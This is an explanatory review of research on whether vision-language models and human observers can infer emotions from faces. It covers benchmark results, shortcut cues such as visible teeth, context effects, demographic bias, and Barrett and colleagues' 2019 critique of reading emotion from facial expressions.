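On the 35 emotions outside the main five, agreement between two experts was only 0.163. All eleven VLMs agreed with an expert significantly better than a second expert did, both on those 35 emotions and on the full 40, but the experts agreed so little that this was easy to do. For "interest", the experts' agreement was slightly below chance, so there was no shared judgment for a model to match.

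Emotions may also be unusually easy to name on generated faces. Image generators learn from captioned pictures, as many VLMs do, so a generated "triumphant" face may exaggerate the features associated with triumph in those pictures. Neither team tested this directly, but Hallmen and colleagues tried their method on real photographs from the FACES collection, in which 171 people posed five emotions and a neutral expression. The models had to choose one of the six labels.

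Reading probabilities raised average accuracy by only 3 percentage points. Six models improved significantly and two got significantly worse. Without the neutral faces, average accuracy fell slightly. FACES has just one correct label per picture, so it can't show whether P(yes) would improve ratings of how strongly a real face expresses an emotion. But these results show that the large improvement on EmoNet-Face-HQ doesn't automatically carry over to a simpler task with real people.

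### High scores on posed photographs

General models can do very well when actors make standard expressions for a camera. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* tested three of them on NimStim, a set of 672 photographs of 43 actors. The labels were the six basic emotions plus "calm" and "neutral". eMHIC's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, a summary of the study by an international mental-health network, gives the scores:

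| Model | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Experimental | 84% | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 0.70 |

This kappa corrects for lucky guesses and, because it is unweighted, counts all errors equally. GPT-4o and Gemini matched human judges overall. Fear was the hardest expression, and the models labeled it as surprise in 36% to 52% of cases. The face-identification network VGG-Face and the students who took the same tests also confused the two.

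NimStim's expressions are posed by actors, so a score of 86% means that GPT-4o is good at recognizing conventional expressions of emotion. A person who is angry in an interview may look nothing like an actor posing anger.

GPT-4o also did well on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, where the task is to choose which of four words best fits a face when only the eye region is shown. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025), it got 90% right, compared with 71% for the average person. Here too, though, a group did better than the model once many people's answers were pooled, according to the paper's subtitle ("the wisdom of crowds beats the wisdom of AI").

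### Lower scores on everyday pictures

Scores fall when the pictures are more varied. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 general models on 11,072 images from the test portions of four established datasets, giving the models a list of possible labels. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched 61.6% of the reference labels, compared with about 13% or 14% for guessing.

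Results differed greatly between datasets. Several models exceeded 70% on RAF-DB, while the best score on AffectNet was 50.5%. People also had difficulty with AffectNet. A panel of students, choosing from a slightly different list of labels, matched its annotators only 46.8% of the time. Most models recognized happiness very well but almost never recognized contempt.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 matched only about 23% of the labels, because they answered "neutral" for most faces. Zhang and colleagues blame blurry pictures. Blur can't be the whole reason, because LLaVA-Next-Mistral-7B, a much smaller open-weight model, scored 72.5% on the same RAF-DB pictures on which GPT-4o scored 22.9%. OpenAI's training may also have made the models tend to avoid judging faces. GPT-4o refused one of the two prompts in the original EmoNet-Face test. Neither study was designed to test this explanation, but a model that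 can label NimStim faces with 86% accuracy can evidently distinguish basic expressions.

Even acted expressions can be difficult. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* compared purpose-built programs with VLMs on four datasets of acted expressions. Average accuracy was about 74% on the two most controlled datasets, but 44% on RAVDESS and 36% on CREMA-D. All of the VLMs were biased toward "happy", and some rarely identified fear, disgust or anger correctly. The models did worst on negative emotions, which are presumably the ones a recruiter would care about most.

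### Moving faces and disagreeing viewers

A photograph doesn't show how an expression develops. In *Chehre*, Azari, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,111 short, silent videos. They asked 203 people at a North American university to film themselves acting out 40 emojis, such as a thinking or dizzy face. To protect participants' privacy, they used software to transfer the movements to artificial faces.

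About 30 other people then watched each video, rated how well up to six words fitted the expression, and picked the best word or "None". Krippendorff's alpha for the best word was 0.305, so viewers often disagreed even though most were students of about the same age. The researchers used the word with the highest average rating as the reference label.

Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that label in 43.5% of the videos and GPT-5.6-Terra in 42.7%. Four open-weight models scored between 20.9% and 33.2%. Random guessing among six words and "None" would be right about 14% of the time.

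These scores are about half of GPT-4o's on NimStim, although GPT-5.6-Terra is a much newer model. The difference must come largely from the tests. Chehre covers far more kinds of expression, and its reference label is sometimes only slightly more popular than the alternatives. Gemini matched the top label on 60% of the 300 videos where viewers agreed most and 27% of the 300 where they agreed least. GPT-5.6-Terra's scores on the same two groups were 59% and 33%.

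Azari's team also tried to reproduce the disagreement between viewers. They ran each model 25 times per video, each time telling it to answer as someone with a different personality, such as a very friendly and submissive person. Averaging these answers raised GPT-5.6-Terra's score from 33% to 44% on the most ambiguous videos, but didn't help on the clearest ones. A single answer may match the average opinion of 30 people poorly partly because it doesn't average over different viewpoints.

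GPT-5.6-Terra also put "None" among its top two choices in 18.2% of the videos even though most viewers saw an expression, compared with 3.4% for Gemini. This resembles the excess of "neutral" answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5, but the open-weight models did it even more often, so it is not limited to OpenAI's models.

GPT-5.6-Terra is the newest commercial model in any of these tests, and most of the other commercial models are considerably older. Azari and colleagues ran it in the summer of 2026 with its reasoning switched off and gave it 32 still frames from each clip instead of the video. Its score may therefore understate what the model could do.

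### Tests against what people say they felt

Very few studies compare a general model's answer with a person's own report of what they felt, and none of the tests above does. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats estimating what a person feels as a separate task that uses physiological recordings such as brain and heart signals. The study of dog pictures and donations collected people's ratings of their own emotions, but it tested FaceReader rather than a general model.

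The nearest comparison uses speech instead of faces. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) used MuSE, a set of 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers rated their own valence and arousal straight after talking. The researchers gave the transcripts to gpt-oss-20B, a general language model they did not train further, and asked it for the same ratings.

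The model's agreement scores were 0.336 for valence and 0.039 for arousal, measured with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is the same calculation as κ_w but for continuous ratings. The model could tell something about whether speakers felt good or bad, but practically nothing about how calm or agitated they felt.

Human observers with access to the recordings did no better on arousal. Agreement between their ratings, averaged over each monologue, and the speakers' own was 0.350 for valence and −0.179 for arousal. Another of the team's models, trained on observers' ratings of podcasts, scored 0.48 when predicting observers' ratings of arousal in MuSE, but only 0.029 when predicting the speakers' own. If the team had tested that model only against observers' ratings, it would have looked fairly good at detecting agitation.

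Agreement was much higher in a second collection, IEMOCAP, where actors performed conversations and later rated their own emotions while watching the recordings. Observers agreed with them at 0.781 for valence and 0.561 for arousal, and gpt-oss-20B scored 0.399 and 0.242. El-Tawil and colleagues think the delay partly explains the difference. Actors watching themselves can see what an observer sees, so their ratings may partly describe how they looked and sounded.

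These results don't apply directly to faces, because a transcript can contain sentences like "I was furious" that are missing from a silent video. Both collections include video, so researchers could run the same comparison on the speakers' faces alone.

Agreement between the model and the speakers also depended on how much the subject mattered to the speaker. The team had gpt-oss-20B estimate each passage's personal significance to the speaker from 1 to 5. In MuSE, the model's valence ratings agreed with the speakers' own at 0.8 for the most significant passages, but agreement was close to zero for the least significant ones. The exact figures deserve some caution because the researchers checked only a tenth of the significance scores by hand, and the same model produced both the significance and valence ratings.

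## Which cues the models use and whose faces they misread

A model can give the right label for a reason that has little to do with emotion. If most of the happy faces in a test show teeth, a program that only detects teeth will get many of them right. Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues looked for this kind of shortcut in VLMs in *Reading Smiles* (2025).

### Visible teeth

One annotator labeled 3,500 photographs from AffectNet, 500 for each of the six basic emotions and 500 neutral, by whether the face showed teeth. Teeth were visible in 378 of the happy faces and 329 of the fearful ones, but in only 112 of the neutral ones.

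By these counts, a program that called every face with visible teeth "happy" and every other face "neutral" would be right about 378 happy faces and 388 neutral ones, or 21.9% of the whole set, compared with 14.3% for guessing. On a test with only happy and neutral faces, it would score 76.6%. The rule would be useless in a job interview, because applicants show their teeth when they talk. Testing on the benchmark can't reveal this problem, because the link between teeth and happiness that the rule relies on is present in the benchmark's pictures.

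Tsangko and colleagues tested ten vision-language models (VLMs) and ViT-FER, a purpose-built expression classifier. For each model, they calculated the share of pictures labeled correctly for each of seven emotions, then averaged the seven shares. The best model, GPT-4o-mini (which they mostly call GPT-4o), averaged 56% on faces with visible teeth and 45% on the others. ViT-FER fell from 46% to 39%, and nearly all the other models also did worse when teeth weren't visible.

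This doesn't prove that the models rely on teeth, because the researchers sorted photographs rather than editing them, and a face with an open mouth may have a stronger expression. People also find such faces easier to read. Raters of the *Toronto Ethnically Diverse face database* correctly labeled 90% of open-mouth happy faces and 80% of closed-mouth ones. A better test would remove only the teeth from a photograph.

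The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini describe each face's teeth, mouth, eyes, eyebrows and forehead, and rate its valence and arousal. They then used linear regression to estimate how much each reported feature contributed to the ratings. Raised eyebrows added 0.64 to valence, on a scale from −1 to +1, and forehead wrinkles subtracted 0.39. Visible teeth added only 0.08. Together, the features accounted for 72% of the variation in valence and 77% in arousal.

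These figures describe how the parts of the model's answer relate to each other. They don't show which features produced the label, because GPT-4o-mini may have chosen "happy" first and then listed features to match. The prompt may have encouraged this, since its sample answer began with "Happiness" and then gave visible teeth, raised eyebrows, no forehead wrinkles and a valence of 0.85.

GPT-4o-mini sometimes reported teeth that weren't visible. On those pictures, its average score across the emotions fell to 33%, and it called most of the faces happy, including every surprised one. Tsangko and colleagues conclude that the model takes teeth as a sign of a smile, and a smile as a sign of happiness. But 61% of its answers on these pictures were correct, so the correct label for many of the faces must have been "happy". The model may have recognized a closed-mouth smile and then wrongly reported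 teeth.

### Dogs on a sofa and dogs behind bars

Changing one part of a picture gives stronger evidence of which cues a model uses. In *Investigating the capabilities of large vision language models in dog emotion recognition*, Martvel, Zamansky and colleagues (2025) cut the dogs out of 1,000 web photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds and had GPT-4o-mini label the results. The creator of the photo collection had labeled the dogs angry, happy, sad or relaxed.

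The dogs' surroundings affected how they were labeled. The same dogs got more "happy" and "relaxed" labels on grass or a sofa. In a clinic, they got more "sad" labels and hardly any "relaxed" ones, and the same happened when the researchers added metal bars to the original photographs.

However, GPT-4o-mini did not perform significantly differently from how it did on the original photographs when the researchers removed the background completely. It could therefore do the task without scenery, although misleading scenery could change its answer. This result doesn't support Martvel and colleagues' suggestion that the models rely mainly on cues other than the dog's own features.

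The study found near-chance performance on a different set of pictures, 1,000 cropped faces of Labradors that were either expecting food or frustrated because they couldn't reach it. None of the eleven models scored above 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o answered for only 12 of the pictures, or 114 when the prompt required an answer. Other researchers had trained a network that reached 89% on the same collection, so the faces contained usable information.

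The low scores can't be attributed to the missing backgrounds alone, because the Labrador pictures also left out the dogs' bodies and covered different emotions from the web photographs. Their labels were based on what the experimenters had done to the dogs, whereas someone labeled the web photographs by looking at them. Models that learn from human descriptions may be much better at matching human impressions of dogs than at detecting frustration.

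People rely on context similarly. In an experiment described in Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals*, people who saw a leash or a treat thought the dog felt good, however it behaved. Yet most of them said they had based their ratings on the dog's behavior.

### Human faces with and without a situation

*Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (Han and Gratch, 2025) examined how people judge emotions using 100 seven-second videos of players reacting to the result of a game for lottery tickets. Each player chooses to split the pot or steal it, and a player who steals takes everything if the other chose to split. To separate the effects of the face and the situation, the study showed some annotators only the face, gave others only a description of the game and its outcome, and gave a third group both.

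Han and Gratch gave GPT-4o-mini four frames from each video and compared its valence ratings with those of the annotators who had both the face and the outcome. The correlation was 0.20 when the model was given only the face and 0.58 when it was also given the outcome. They don't report a correlation for the outcome alone, so it isn't clear how much the face contributed to the 0.58.

They also tested a formula for how people might combine the two, called Bayesian Cue Integration:

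P(e | c, f) ∝ P(e | f) × P(e | c) / P(e)

Here e is the emotion, f is the face, c is the context and ∝ means "is proportional to". As an invented example, suppose a player smiles after losing the whole pot, and joy and anger are the only possible emotions and equally likely beforehand. The probability of joy is 0.6 given only the smile, and the probability of anger is 0.9 given only the loss. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for joy and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for anger, so the combined probability of anger is 0.36 / (0.06 + 0.36), or about 86%.

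People gave more weight to expressive faces. For the most expressive third of the videos, 82% of the judgments made with both kinds of information were closer to the face-only judgments. When Han and Gratch told GPT-4o-mini how expressive each face was and had it adjust the weights, its correlation with observers' judgments rose to 0.68. This closer agreement might not make the model better at detecting what players felt, because a player who has just lost everything might smile broadly to hide it.

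Other researchers have hidden or degraded the face. Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Face Is Not All You Need*, tested seven models on 2,000 video clips with seven possible labels. Gemini 3.1 Flash correctly labeled 50.8% of the silent clips with intact faces and 48.4% of those with badly degraded faces, where it had to rely mostly on bodies and settings. The two groups seem to contain different clips, so the scores are only roughly comparable. In *DEEMO* (2025), by contrast, video with masked faces was the least useful of four sources of information. Transcripts were the most useful, with 66.7% accuracy.

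None of these studies deliberately paired a face with surroundings that conflict with its expression. A human version of the dog experiment would paste the same scowling person into a birthday party and a courtroom, but researchers do not appear to have published such a test of current VLMs.

Context can help a model interpret a face. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a paper about people who work alongside robots, argues that models should consider the task and what the robot has just done. Similarly, knowing that the sound had dropped out would help a model interpret the job applicant's scowl. The applicant's race or sex is not evidence about the sound, so a model that uses either to interpret the scowl is relying on a stereotype instead of information about the applicant's situation.

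Some settings are harder to classify. Patients in a clinic may be sad more often than people on sofas, but a clinic also has nurses, and some patients get good news. Whether a cue is relevant also depends on the question. A lost poker pot is relevant to how a player probably feels, but arguably not to which emotion the player's face appears to show.

### Higher accuracy on positive emotions

Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, reported a positivity bias in three Gemini models, meaning that the models were more accurate on positive emotions than on negative ones. The study covered body gestures and voices, not faces. These are the results for gestures:

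| | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 64.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemini Flash 2 | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| Gemini Pro 2 | 85.4% | 58.8% |

There were only 14 positive and 20 negative gestures, but people found the two groups about equally difficult. The models' gap between positive and negative expressions was smaller for voices. Flash 2 scored 56.8% on positive voices and 42.7% on negative ones, while Pro 1.5 showed no significant difference.

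Many of the errors replaced one negative emotion with another. For example, the models often mistook sadness for disgust and fear for shame. This kind of bias therefore doesn't necessarily lead a model to label sad people as happy.

*Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* reports that, on one set of posed photographs, four of the five VLMs recognized happiness almost perfectly but identified none of the fearful faces. By contrast, Jia and colleagues found that three small models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series got 12% to 21% of happy clips right and 35% to 57% of angry ones. Those clips included sound and degraded faces, so the task was different.

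Tae, Park and Choi (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models See Emotions Like Humans?*, found that the five VLMs they tested rated positive expressions as more positive than people did, and negative expressions as more negative.

### Race, sex, age and disability

In 2018, before VLMs became common, Rhue tested commercial emotion-recognition systems on photographs of basketball players. Tae and colleagues cite that study as evidence of demographic disparities in such systems. Disparities found with ordinary photographs are hard to interpret, because the people pictured may have had different expressions.

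Tae and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with generated faces. They made 240 neutral faces of Black, white and Korean men and women, then used an image editor to give each one five emotional expressions. Including the neutral originals, the set had 1,440 pictures, with the same number for every combination of race, sex and expression.

The gap in accuracy between racial groups was 3.9 percentage points for the commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and between 9.4 and 17.1 points for the three open-weight models. The biases of Gemma 3 and LLaMA 3.2 affected different groups and went in different directions.

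The image editor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, may have drawn sadness more convincingly on some faces than on others, so equal numbers of pictures don't guarantee equally clear expressions. Its pictures may also have been easier for the related Gemini model to read.

Some tests have found no racial gap. Tae and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Refoua and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4o performed consistently on versions of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test with white, Black and Korean faces, scoring above the 85th percentile of people on each. The human raters of the Toronto database also showed no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups, although ethnicity had a small effect on how much they agreed with one another.

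A gap can come from the pictures, the raters or the model. Suppose a model labels 30% of men's neutral faces angry but only 15% of women's. Men's faces might resemble angry expressions even at rest, as *The Expressive Triad* predicts. The raters may also have been biased. Tae and colleagues cite research showing that observers associate men's faces with anger. A model trained on those observers' labels could learn the same association, and a test that used similar labels would count the resulting answers as correct.

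A model can also exaggerate a human bias. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o judged people's competence from irrelevant facial features. Its choice of face matched the prediction from human ratings 87.8% of the time, compared with an estimated 62.7% for people. The experiment tested judgments of character, not emotion, but emotion labels could show the same effect.

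Edited pairs of photographs can help separate these causes. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes 480 images in which researchers changed only facial features related to race and gender, leaving the clothes and background alone. Five VLMs still treated the groups differently, and the size of the difference depended on the task. One task was recommending a salary, but none involved naming an emotion.

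For emotion labels, researchers could show such pairs to both the model and a new panel of raters:

| Does the edit change the model's label? | Does it change the raters' label? | Likely source of the original gap |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Different expressions or settings in the original photographs |
| No | Yes | Bias in the reference labels |
| Yes | No | The model |
| Yes | Yes | A bias that the model shares with people |

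FACS coders would need to check that the edit hadn't changed the expression, for instance by lowering the brows. Researchers should also report which wrong labels each group gets, because accuracy alone can hide differences between groups. A model could be 80% accurate for both men and women but mislabel the remaining men as angry and the remaining women as neutral.

There is less evidence about age. *Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) tested five VLMs for bias by age, gender, race and skin tone. It found bias in all five and concluded that such tests need several wordings of each question. However, its benchmark measures demographic bias in general rather than errors in emotion labels.

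Researchers seem to have given disability even less attention when testing how VLMs label emotions. Someone with partial facial paralysis may smile with only one side of the mouth or be unable to raise an eyebrow, so the usual cues could be missing. Testing a model on such faces would require asking the people themselves what they felt, because raters unfamiliar with the condition might make the same mistakes as the model.

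## The 2019 review of whether faces reveal feelings

To find mistakes that a model shares with human raters, researchers need separate evidence of how people move their faces when they feel an emotion. Barrett and colleagues reviewed that evidence in 2019 and compared it with what they call the common view, the belief that each emotion has its own pattern of facial movements, so people can read the emotion from the face.

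### Five authors and a practical question

The five authors came from different fields. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, had criticized basic emotion theory in print since at least 2006. That theory holds that certain emotions, such as anger and fear, each evolved with a typical expression. Ralph Adolphs, of the California Institute of Technology, had studied the brain structures people use to perceive emotion in faces. Seth Pollak, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had studied how children's early experiences affect that ability. Aleix Martinez, an engineer at Ohio State University, works on software that detects facial movements. Stacy Marsella, of Northeastern and the University of Glasgow, works on virtual humans, computer characters that interact with people.

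To write the review together, they set aside the dispute over what emotions are. They asked whether the evidence is strong enough to justify how technology companies, courts, security agencies and others use it. They adapted their standards for strong and weak evidence from earlier researchers and had colleagues comment on a draft. They also criticized some of their own past work. Adolphs and Pollak had each run studies with photographs of posed scowls and described them as research on recognizing expressions of emotion.

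The review concentrates on the six basic emotions because researchers have studied them most. A database search for "facial expression" together with those six returned more than 700 entries, while a similar search with love, shame, contempt, hate, interest, distress and guilt returned fewer than 70. The review covers production studies, which measure how people move their faces during an emotional episode, and perception studies, in which observers report which emotion they see. The participants included adults in many countries, infants, children and people blind from birth.

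### Four conditions for reading an emotion from a face

Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for inferring an emotion from a facial expression: reliability, specificity, generalizability and validity.

Reliability is how often people feeling an emotion make the expected face. If people scowl in 30 of 100 episodes of anger, the reliability of scowling is 30%. Specificity depends on how rarely people make that face when they don't feel that emotion. Scowling would be perfectly specific to anger if people never scowled for other reasons, such as sadness, confusion or concentration.

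Generalizability means that the same pattern appears in other studies, situations and groups of people. For example, American students in a laboratory might tend to scowl when angry, while applicants in a video interview might not.

Validity requires that the person is in the expected state. Suppose researchers insult volunteers, record a lot of scowls and conclude that scowls express anger. If the insult only puzzled the volunteers, the conclusion is wrong no matter how many scowled.

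Validity is the hardest condition to check because no objective measure identifies an emotion. During anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. So researchers usually ask participants what they feel, or assume that an event such as an electric shock caused a particular emotion. Barrett and colleagues found that studies almost never address validity, so they evaluated the evidence on the other three conditions.

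The review counted a reliability or specificity of 70% to 90% as strong support for the common view, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. Many studies test only whether a result is better than chance, which is a much lower standard. In an experiment with 51 different faces, guessing would match the scowl with anger about 2% of the time. Observers who matched them 10% of the time would do five times better than chance but still be wrong 90% of the time.

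### How often people make the expected face

For adults, the review relies mainly on a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Its expanded 2018 version covered 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted facial expression in 22% of emotional episodes, with averages for individual emotions ranging from 11% to 35%. Pocket's *facial expressions do not reveal emotions*, a reposted article that makes the same argument as the review, reports that people scowl in about 35% of episodes of anger.

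The meta-analysis also examined whether stronger emotions came with stronger expressions. The average correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Individual studies that Barrett and colleagues describe also found that the expected face was usually absent:

| Emotion | People observed | Expected face | How often they made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Children in disputes at home | Scowl | 16% |
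| Anger | One-year-olds with an arm held still | Angry face | 24% |
| Fear | One-year-olds approached by a masked stranger | Fearful face | 13% |
| Fear | Children aged 4 to 7 when a screaming face interrupts a computer game | Wide eyes and a gasp | 38% |
| Happiness | Judo fighters who had just won a match | Smile with raised cheeks | 15% and 21%, in two studies |

The children at home expressed anger more with their voices than with their faces. They raised their voices in 42% of the angry situations and whined in about 21%.

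There is less evidence on specificity, because most studies don't report how often people make a face without feeling the matching emotion. The results from the one-year-olds suggest that specificity can be very low. When someone held a child's arm still, 54% of the children made the face associated with surprise, more than twice as many as made the angry one. When the masked stranger approached, 37% made the face associated with joy.

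People match the predicted faces much better when they pose. In two studies, college students from several countries showed how they express various emotions. The evidence that they made the predicted faces was moderate to strong for anger, fear and surprise. So people's beliefs about their own expressions seem to differ from what their faces do.

### A later meta-analysis and a dispute over its meaning

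Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) returned to the question in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* One stricter analysis included only studies that had used FACS coding to check for the full predicted expression. The average co-occurrence was 0.13, so the full expression accompanied roughly one emotional episode in eight.

A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. It describes the association as up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. It also objects that the main analyses left out studies that followed the same person through several emotional episodes, and that the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement. According to the reply, including these studies would have made the association stronger.

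Both sides can be right about the numbers. A correlation of about 0.3 is large for social psychology, where researchers mostly study average tendencies in groups. But it means that one measure accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other (0.3 squared). A psychologist can reasonably call that a reliable relationship, but a recruiter would learn little from it about whether a particular applicant is angry.

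### How much one scowl reveals

The earlier interview calculation, in which about 9% of scowls came from anger, used only invented numbers. This version takes the scowling rate for anger from published research and again covers 1,000 moments:

- Applicants are angry in 50 of the moments. This is an assumption.
- They scowl in 30% of the angry moments. This is a round figure from the upper part of the range in the 2018 meta-analysis.
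- They scowl in 10% of the other 950 moments. This is also an assumption.

Anger then accounts for only 15 of the 110 scowls, or about 14%. A recruiter who took every scowl as a sign of anger would be wrong about six times out of seven.

The scowl does provide some information, since it raises the probability of anger from 5% to 14%. The size of the increase depends on how much more often people scowl when they are angry:

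odds of anger after a scowl = odds before × (scowling rate when angry / scowling rate otherwise)

Before the scowl, the odds that an applicant is angry are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Angry applicants scowl three times as often as the others, so a scowl raises the odds to 3 to 19, which is again a probability of about 14%.

Changing one input at a time shows what would make a scowl more informative:

| Change | Scowls from anger | All scowls | Share from anger |
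|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 110 | 14% |
| Applicants scowl in 90% of angry moments | 45 | 140 | 32% |
| Applicants scowl in 1% of other moments | 15 | 24.5 | 61% |
| Applicants are angry in 500 of the moments | 150 | 200 | 75% |

Even if angry applicants almost always scowled, most scowls would still have another cause. A scowl would be much stronger evidence of anger if applicants rarely scowled at other times. A recruiter who has just met an applicant doesn't know whether that person rarely scowls except in anger, though an old friend might.

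Better software would not solve this problem, because the calculation already assumes that the program detects every scowl and never reports one by mistake.

### How the task and the situation affect observers

Observers agree on which emotion a face shows much more often than people make the expected face when they feel that emotion. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2002 meta-analysis of 87 perception experiments with more than 22,000 participants. People judging faces from their own culture chose the expected label about 72% to 93% of the time, depending on the emotion.

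However, nearly all of those experiments used posed faces and had participants choose from a short list of emotion words. A participant who sees a scowl and a list with "happy", "sad" and "angry" can reach "angry" by elimination. In a later study, people from several countries labeled faces in their own words. None of the six faces closest to the predicted expressions got its expected label more than half the time. CLIP's zero-shot labels also depend on a supplied list.

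Describing a situation can also change how people label a face. In experiments from 1996, people called a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled" after reading a story that fit those words. They were also more likely to see fear in a scowl if the story described danger.

The timing of an expression matters too. In one experiment, people played a game in which they could cooperate or compete with a virtual human. They competed more when the character smiled after a competitive move than when it smiled after cooperating, even though it played the same strategy in both cases. A program given only a cropped picture of the face could not tell those smiles apart.

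### Professional actors with detailed scenarios

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann, Barrett and colleagues, 2021) examines both how people produce expressions and how others interpret them. Earlier studies often gave untrained people one bare prompt per emotion, such as that they had been insulted and were very angry about it. Barrett argues in Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* that such prompts encourage stereotyped faces.

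The team used 604 photographs of professional actors from two books by Howard Schatz, who had written a detailed scenario for each picture. In one, a biker comes out of a bar just as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. The team had 839 people read the scenarios without the photographs and rate how strongly each would evoke 13 emotions: the basic six plus amusement, awe, contempt, embarrassment, interest, pride and shame. The team then assigned each scenario to its highest-rated emotion.

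Three experts then coded the actors' facial movements with FACS. The researchers could not use software for this because the experts found that it made systematic errors on some action units. They compared each actor's face with the predicted face for the scenario's emotion:

match score = 2 × (action units the two faces share) / (total action units in both faces)

Suppose the predicted face for anger has units 4, 5, 7 and 23, and the actor's face has units 4, 7 and 25. The two faces have seven units in total. Units 4 and 7 appear in both and are counted once for each face, so the score is 4/7, or 0.57. Two faces with the same units score 1.

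For most emotions, the median score was below 0.4, which the researchers considered weak. The exceptions were awe (0.63), happiness (0.50), fear (0.44) and surprise (0.44), but awe had only two photographs. Anger had the most photographs, 128, but its median was also below 0.4.

The results for specificity were also poor. The team calculated what share of the photographs matching each emotion's predicted face came from scenarios for other emotions. Even the lowest share, for anger, was 48%. The share for anger would probably be higher in job interviews, because about a fifth of the actors' scenarios were angry ones, and applicants are presumably angry much less often.

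The team also grouped similar scenarios without deciding in advance which emotions to find. They got 80 groups, 34 of which had at least moderately similar faces. Only one of these resembled a predicted expression, the one for fear, and another resembled a mixture of fear and surprise. Some of the other groups may be coincidences, since most of those with the highest scores contained only two to four photographs.

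To measure the effect of context, the researchers had 842 people rate the faces alone and 845 rate the faces together with their scenarios. Ratings of the two together correlated more strongly with ratings of the scenario alone (median 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (median 0.66). In an analysis that separated the two influences, the scenario contributed more than the face for every emotion except anger.

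The balance can change with the material. In Han and Gratch's videos of people playing for lottery tickets, observers relied mostly on the face when it was very expressive. But neither result shows which source is better for detecting a feeling. Le Mau and colleagues did not measure what the actors felt, and actors choose expressions for an audience. Their study does show that skilled actors don't need the standard faces to portray emotions, and that a model given only the face lacks much of the information people use.

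### What the review does not claim

Barrett and colleagues object to confident conclusions about an individual, such as inferring happiness from a smile. They do not claim that faces are meaningless or that people move them at random. In the 2017 version of the meta-analysis, people made the predicted face more often than chance for every emotion except fear. Barrett and colleagues also conclude that infants' faces, along with their voices and bodies, reliably signal distress and interest.

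The interview example shows how both can be true. Angry applicants scowl three times as often as others, a difference that a large study would easily detect. Yet 86% of the scowls occur when the applicant isn't angry.

The review also suggests improving methods by following individuals through many situations and combining facial movements with posture, voice, bodily signals and information about the surroundings. It notes that some software, such as a program that detects drowsy drivers, doesn't need to infer an emotion at all.

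A commentary published with the review makes a similar proposal, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. It notes that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful even if they don't match the six categories one to one, and it recommends measuring the head, body and voice as well as the face.

### Objections to the methods

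Barrett and colleagues argue that differences in how researchers induce emotions can't account for so much variation. They considered whether the low figures might reflect weak emotions, since a film clip in a laboratory may cause only mild irritation and people may need to be furious before they scowl. But they point out that studies in everyday settings give similar results. The judo fighters had just won real matches, yet few of them made the predicted smile. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

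Le Mau and colleagues also tested the effect of intensity by keeping only the 444 most intense scenarios. The average match score was 0.30, compared with 0.32 for all scenarios. This is limited evidence of intensity's effect, because an intense scenario doesn't necessarily cause an intense feeling in an actor.

Another objection is that the scoring is too strict. An angry person might only lower the brows and tighten the lips, and a test for the full expression would count that as a failure. But the 2017 meta-analysis included studies that measured single movements from the predicted face, and the results for full expressions were even lower. Le Mau and colleagues note that the cut-offs came from researchers who support basic emotion theory. But those researchers had proposed them for perception studies, and Barrett and colleagues presumed that they would also suit production studies.

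Lenient scoring may also overstate the evidence. Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier summary of studies that looked for the predicted facial movements. Only 5 of the 14 studies that used rigorous FACS coding found some or all of the movements, while all 9 that used a less reliable version of FACS designed for emotions reported support. Barrett and colleagues suspect that coders are more easily biased when they judge whether someone is "displaying happiness" than when they record one movement at a time.

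Supporters of basic emotion theory also argue that people hide or change their expressions to follow social rules. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* similarly argues that whether an emotion comes with an expression depends on the benefits and drawbacks of showing it to others. For example, a job applicant who is angry with the recruiter has a reason not to scowl. Barrett and colleagues reply that infants can't deliberately mask their feelings, yet their faces don't reliably match the theory's predictions either. Whatever its cause, this variation makes an emotion harder to read from a face.

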